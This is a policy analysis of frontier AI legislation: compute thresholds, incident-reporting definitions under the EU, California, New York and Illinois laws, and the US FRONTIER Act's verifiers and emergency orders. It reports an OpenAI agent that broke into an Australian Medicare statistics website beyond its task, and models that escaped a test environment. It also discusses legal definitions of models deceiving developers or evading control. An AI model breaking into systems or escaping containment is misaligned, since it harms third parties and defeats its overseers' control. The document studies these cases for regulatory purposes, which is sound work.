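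The second effect can be large. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models between 2012 and 2023. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 3^*t* operations after *t* years, or about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Early in the third year it would fall below the EU's threshold as well. The law would still cover the most advanced developers, because they spend more each year. It would not cover companies a few years behind them, even though a model's help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous when that model is no longer the best.

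A Chinese model shows that the gap already matters. Its developer, Moonshot AI, trained the original Kimi K2 in 2025 on 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 32 billion of its parameters active at a time. A common estimate of training computation is

*C* ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

which gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 operations. This is less than a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the American one. Later versions had more training, so their totals are higher. But Anthropic found that one of them, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that led the US government to act against Fable 5.

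Developers can also improve a finished model by running more computation each time someone uses it. The model can reason for longer, try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or divide a large task among several copies. This computation doesn't count towards the threshold in any of the four laws. A model could therefore become much more capable after release without any new training, because a user paid for more attempts.

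The state laws count the computation used to train a model further after its main training run, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's explanatory text also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data. The state laws do not mention such data, so it is unclear whether they would count the computation a large model uses to produce answers for training a small one. Makers of synthetic drugs exploited similar gaps by changing a molecule, but an AI developer might fall outside the state laws simply by trying to save money.

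There is still a good case for keeping a compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that training computation tracks performance more closely than a model's size or the amount of its training data does, and is difficult to manipulate. Tests of a model's abilities have to wait until there is a model to test, and they may miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. California tells its Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. A compute threshold meets all three conditions better than any known test of capability.

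The compute threshold works best as one of two ways to bring a model under the law. In May 2024 California's Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have kept the required level of ability fixed as methods improved, without an agency having to act. Later amendments replaced this test with the $100 million cost minimum, which would have excluded more and more models as computing became cheaper. The EU kept a second route, since the Commission can designate individual models. That route depends on an official noticing the model and being willing to act, whereas California's May 2024 wording would have depended on developers admitting that their models performed well enough to be covered.

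Legislators can also set different computing thresholds for different hazards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A specialised model may be dangerous in its own field even when trained with a thousandth of the computation.

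### The Medicare breach under the four laws

An incident in Australia shows how these definitions apply in practice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from official emails and messages. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation".

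OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, uses for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access.

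Suppose all four laws had been in force and applied to events in Australia, and the agent ran on a model above every threshold. The state laws share a four-part definition of a "critical safety incident".

The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and nobody gained such access to OpenAI's weights. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agent did something like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but the damage was far below the $1 billion minimum. An argument that any harm from such conduct is enough would be weak, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes that minimum.

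The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody was hurt. The last is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agent tricked a government server, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it deceived OpenAI. If the logs showed that it had hidden its actions, this part might apply. The law excludes evaluations designed to provoke deception, but the agent's task, which was about medical spending, was not one of them.

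The state laws would therefore probably not have required a report. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" leads to much the same result. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category might have applied if the agent had taken personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but OpenAI found no sign that it had.

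The EU code of practice is more demanding. Under it, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. A break-in at a government health website may well qualify. But the code is supposed to explain the act, and the act's definition does not mention cybersecurity. OpenAI has signed the code, so the Commission could ask why it had not followed it. OpenAI could answer that the breach was too minor to be serious, or that the act does not cover models in training. The second argument would be weaker because the agent was acting on real websites.

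| Law | Was a report required? | Deadline if it was, counting from 12 August | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not under the act; perhaps under its code | 17 August | Whether a limited break-in is "serious", and whether the rules cover a model in training |
| SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August | Whether the agent deceived OpenAI |
| RAISE | Probably not | 15 August | The same, and when OpenAI knew enough |
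| SB 315 | Probably not | 15 August | The same, and when OpenAI knew enough |

Even a clear duty to report might not have produced an early warning. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The evidence had been in OpenAI's logs since June, but a company probably does not "learn" something that none of its staff has read. If so, the 54 days between the breach and 12 August would not count toward the deadline, and a company that checks its logs less often would get more time to report. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to review, within a fixed period, what their agents do on the internet.

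The reports would also have gone to officials in California, New York, Illinois or Brussels, who could have passed the information on, but Australia had no right to it. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for its own AI safety law, which it wants to introduce in 2027.

Earlier drafts of the American laws would have covered more incidents. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model's autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. An agent that breaks into a government system when asked to do research comes much closer to that description. In California, late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

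That change saves companies from reporting trivial events, which could easily overwhelm a regulator with a small staff. But an agency needs to hear about near misses if it is to act before a catastrophe. New York's regulator may be able to restore some of this reporting, since its rulemaking power lets it consider new requirements. California and Illinois would have to amend their statutes to do the same.

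All three state laws could also lose much of their force if Congress overrides them. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects these laws to be among the most affected by a draft federal bill that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

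## The frontier AI bills before the US Congress

The main federal bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, would displace much of what the state laws require, but it would also let the commerce secretary take a dangerous model off the market, which none of those laws allows. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Two more members from each party joined them.

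The FRONTIER Act grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, overrides fewer state laws.

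In September the bill was still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. If no version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

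### What the July text fixes and what it delegates

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, defines catastrophic risk in the statute itself, and officials could not add to the kinds of conduct it covers. It sets the same minimum harm as the state laws and lists much the same three kinds of conduct by a model: helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. The weapons include cyber weapons, which the state laws do not mention, and help counts only if it is not publicly available.

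A developer's duties depend on its size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer is "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor each year to check that it does. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire an outside verifier. Because a developer must meet both tests, a start-up that spent $5 billion on training but sold almost nothing would be exempt from the framework, audit and verifier requirements.

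A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run most of the system. The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The ban on lowering them would protect small companies from an agency that wants to extend its reach, and the power to raise them would let ordinary models drop out of the law as computing gets cheaper. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that capture every model presenting a catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. Covering a model like the original Kimi K2, which used about 3% of the threshold, would take a new statute. The European Commission, by contrast, can move its threshold in either direction.

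The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations through notice and comment. The regulations would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, create a licensing system for verifiers, and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. The minimum requirements are the part of the bill closest to a broad mandate, because the Under Secretary would have to review them every year and update them as "necessary or appropriate".

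Those requirements may not bind anyone. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes frameworks as conforming to them. But the section that requires developers to write a framework lists its contents without mentioning the regulations, and its fines apply only to violations of that section. A company could exploit this in court, so the sponsors should fix it.

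The 180-day deadline is also optimistic. The median federal rule takes 13 months, and after 2010 both financial regulators missed a deadline of about a year. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment even if the regulations were late. But the duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one, and licensing depends on the regulations. If the Under Secretary took all 180 days to issue them and then licensed a verifier immediately, companies could still wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire one. The first report might take another six months. Any further delay in the regulations would postpone verification by the same amount, which gives the largest developers a reason to welcome delay.

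### Outside verifiers

The verifiers would have more freedom to adapt than anyone else under the bill. Each would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Applicants for a verifier's licence would propose their own tests and explain how they would keep them up to date, so a new test would not need a new regulation. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technical change made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier that learned of a new ability that undermined its last report would have seven days to disclose this. It would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the commerce secretary.

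A verifier could not force a developer to act, though. The developer would have to describe how it planned to make the recommended corrections, but the section does not expressly require it to make them. The Under Secretary might be able to add such a requirement, since the licensing regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action".

The bill also defines "acceptable" loosely, requiring only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to produce $500 billion in benefits would pass even if its developer saw a 1% chance that it would cause $10 trillion in damage, because the expected loss would be only $100 billion.

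A larger problem is that most of the verifiers do not exist yet. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* therefore argues that the government should do the checking at first and gradually hand it to private verifiers if a healthy market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its main requirements depend on evaluation methods that nobody has developed. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification would wait until a suitable organisation got a licence. A government testing team would be a sensible fallback, and the Commerce Department already has one in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

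### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" but does not specify how soon the harm itself must be expected.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and would take effect when the company received it. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent, but would have to explain why in writing. The company could then request a hearing within ten days. The secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require a written finding that gives its factual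 basis and reasons.

In the slowest case, a company served with a provisional order on day 0 asks for a hearing on day 10 and gets a decision on day 40. The secretary must issue a final order by day 45, when the provisional order lapses. The final order lapses on day 135, but the secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, as often as new findings support it.

| Power | Trigger | Decision-maker | Power to update | Time limit | Review |
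|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Enactment | Under Secretary | Yes, with a review every year | First version due in 180 days | Ordinary lawsuits |
| Coverage thresholds | Review at least every two years | Under Secretary | Upwards only | At least 180 days' notice of a change | Ordinary lawsuits |
| Provisional order | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Repeat order only on materially different facts | 45 days | Departmental hearing; before a final order, courts hear only constitutional claims |
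| Final order | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Renewable on a new finding | 90 days | Federal court in Washington, then an appeal |
| For comparison: June 2026 export order | Feared use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce secretary | At any time, by letter | None | Lawsuit possible, on limited grounds |

These orders would clearly improve on the June letter. Each would have to describe the danger, list the conditions for lifting the restrictions and identify any correction that would satisfy the secretary. The secretary could restrict one function or one group of users and leave the rest of the model running. Congress would receive a copy within three days, but the public would see only final orders.

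Under the bill, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, no judge could ever rule on whether the evidence supported it. The bill would therefore allow a shutdown more than twice as long as the 18-day one in June, on weak evidence and without ordinary review. The bar on repeat orders limits the damage, but 45 days is a long time for a newly released product to be off the market. The limit on review is also legally risky, because wilfully violating an order could bring up to ten years in prison. In *Touby*, two justices accepted a temporary ban on drugs only because a defendant could challenge it at trial. A simple remedy would be to let a court suspend any provisional order that plainly lacked evidence.

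### The only route for federal officials

Section 8 of the bill would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried to use any other means.

This clause probably would not have prevented the June order. Lutnick justified the order by saying that foreign military intelligence might use the models, and a future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the clause did not apply. The clause does cover actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a judge would have to decide what the official's real reason was. As a side effect, an official can avoid the hearing, the time limits and the duty to state conditions for lifting the order by calling a danger serious but not catastrophic.

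If Congress extended the clause to every federal restriction based on what a model can do, officials would have no fallback against hazards outside the bill's definition. Fairness is a good reason to want a single emergency procedure, but that procedure would need to cover more kinds of danger.

### Broader bills and proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act appears to cover more. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill, which is by Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against AI systems that could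 cause catastrophic harm. The requirement on developers is valuable under any legal design, because an order to stop is useless if the company cannot obey it.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to put models trained with more than 10^26 operations through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system. This approach postpones the hardest drafting until officials have tested some models, much as Schuett and colleagues recommend, but Congress would then have to act again.

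Other proposals are less developed. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks. The same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Liability does not require a list of hazards, but courts award damages only after somebody has been hurt. In June Anthropic's chief executive requested a statutory power to block releases. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power partly meets that request, but the bill does not require approval before release.

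### A hazard that is not on the list

Suppose that in 2028 many power companies use the same frontier model to balance their grids. Before anyone is hurt, a researcher discovers that every copy responds to a certain rare fault by cutting off supply. If the fault occurred during a cold spell, the copies would together cause a blackout that could kill hundreds of people.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the number of possible deaths is high enough for a catastrophic risk, but the model's conduct does not fit the bill's definition. The model is not helping anyone make a weapon. A person who made the same mistake at a control desk would not have committed murder or assault. The model has not evaded anyone's control either, because the power companies told it to manage the grid. The commerce secretary therefore could not issue an emergency order. The Under Secretary could not use the framework regulations,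 because a framework deals only with catastrophic risks as defined in the bill. A verifier might notice and mention the problem, but would have no duty to refer it.

Energy regulators could still restrict how power companies use the model. States could too, because the bill preserves their power over businesses that use AI. That might be enough for this hazard, but it would work less well if the same flaw affected hospitals, water companies and airports, which each have a different regulator. If these restrictions weren't enough, Congress would have to amend the definition.

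The AI Kill Switch Act would probably let Homeland Security act, because the model could cause catastrophic harm and the trigger, as Lieu's office describes it, doesn't require a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. The department would need to consult two other officials, which could take hours. It could then order the developer to suspend the grid function until an update was ready. The developer might argue that "catastrophic harm" was too vague, but a test showing how hundreds of people could die would be strong evidence.

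If the researcher also found that the model would write a working cyber weapon to trigger the fault, using techniques that are not public, the danger would fit the first item in the FRONTIER Act's definition. The commerce secretary could then suspend the model the same day. The FRONTIER Act can therefore be as quick as the broader bill, but only if the danger fits the Act's definition. Adding "any other risk of comparable severity" to that definition would cover both versions of the example.

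Events have already shown how soon a fixed list can need revising. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. By 24 August, when the FRONTIER Act was a month old, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add provisions on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### Criticisms of the FRONTIER Act

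*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the definitions establishes the Under Secretary, who must write all the regulations. The July text provides no money for this work, and it lets the government charge large developers fees only to cover the cost of a public register. The lack of money is a serious weakness, since the EPA blamed a staff shortage when it missed its chemical deadlines. Congress could provide the money in a separate spending bill, and the emergency power would not have to wait for the regulations. But the commerce secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing even a provisional order, so leaving the post empty could cause legal trouble in an emergency.

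The Under Secretary would also have no power to inspect a laboratory or subpoena documents. As a partial substitute, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of the largest developers at any time and see the verifier's unredacted report and supporting material. Smaller developers would mainly supply their own account of their risks. They would choose the level of danger at which they take precautions, and their auditors would check only whether they had followed their own frameworks. The minimum requirements could correct this if they turn out to be binding. The Under Secretary would learn little about a start-up too small to need a framework unless it reported an incident.

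Employees could fill some of these gaps. The bill would create a confidential channel for anyone to report a critical safety incident, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises its lack of whistleblower provisions. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the earlier draft protected whistleblowers well, and that under the new bill an employee could lose their job after reporting a danger. Restoring that protection would take little effort and would help the government learn of unforeseen hazards sooner than any change to the definitions would.

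Critics also object to the loss of state laws. The bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risks. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The clause has no delayed start date, so it would apply from enactment, while the federal reporting system could take 180 days and the frameworks a year. During that time developers might have fewer legal duties than they do now. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that the federal requirements might not survive in court, which could leave neither state nor federal rules in place. Congress could avoid both problems by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

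Supporters can reasonably defend the bill on substance. In a press release copied at Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, praises its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". The federal definition of a critical safety incident is also wider, covering any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it did not need to report the Medicare breach.

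The emergency power raises the opposite worry, that officials will do too much. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* asks whether the administration would have restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers similar to Fable 5, after the same kind of warning. It supports government vetting of frontier models before release, but argues that vetting is worthless if the outcome depends on a company's relationship with the White House. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and hearings would make favouritism easier to detect, but would not stop a secretary from investigating one company and ignoring another. If the secretary has published testing methods, a final order must include an assessment that applies them, but the bill doesn't require the secretary to publish any. The best protection would be to require publication and apply the methods to every comparable model.

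### Skipping notice and comment

The FRONTIER Act would subject all of its regulations to the ordinary rulemaking procedure, with its narrow "good cause" exception. If agencies are too slow for AI, as Mark and Scher worry, a more radical option is to exempt AI licensing from that procedure. Congress can do this, and did so for most decisions under the 2018 export control law.

An exemption from notice and comment would speed up general requirements, such as a new test that every applicant for a licence must pass. It would do less for decisions about single models, which do not usually need notice and comment. It would also remove a useful check, because outside researchers often know more than officials about how a test can fail, and public comments let them explain this before the rule takes effect. An exempt agency could abolish a safeguard as quickly as it created one, as the Department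 of Energy did with its rule on shower heads.

Exempting only new safeguards from the full rulemaking procedure would keep most of the benefit. Congress could let the regulator adopt a safeguard immediately if it published evidence of a severe risk, then require it to take comments and issue a permanent rule within, say, a year. Weakening or repealing a safeguard would still need the full procedure. The temporary period must be long enough to finish the permanent rule, and six months was too short for OSHA. If the agency missed the deadline, the safeguard could stay in force until a court ordered otherwise, giving companies a reason to help the agency finish on time.
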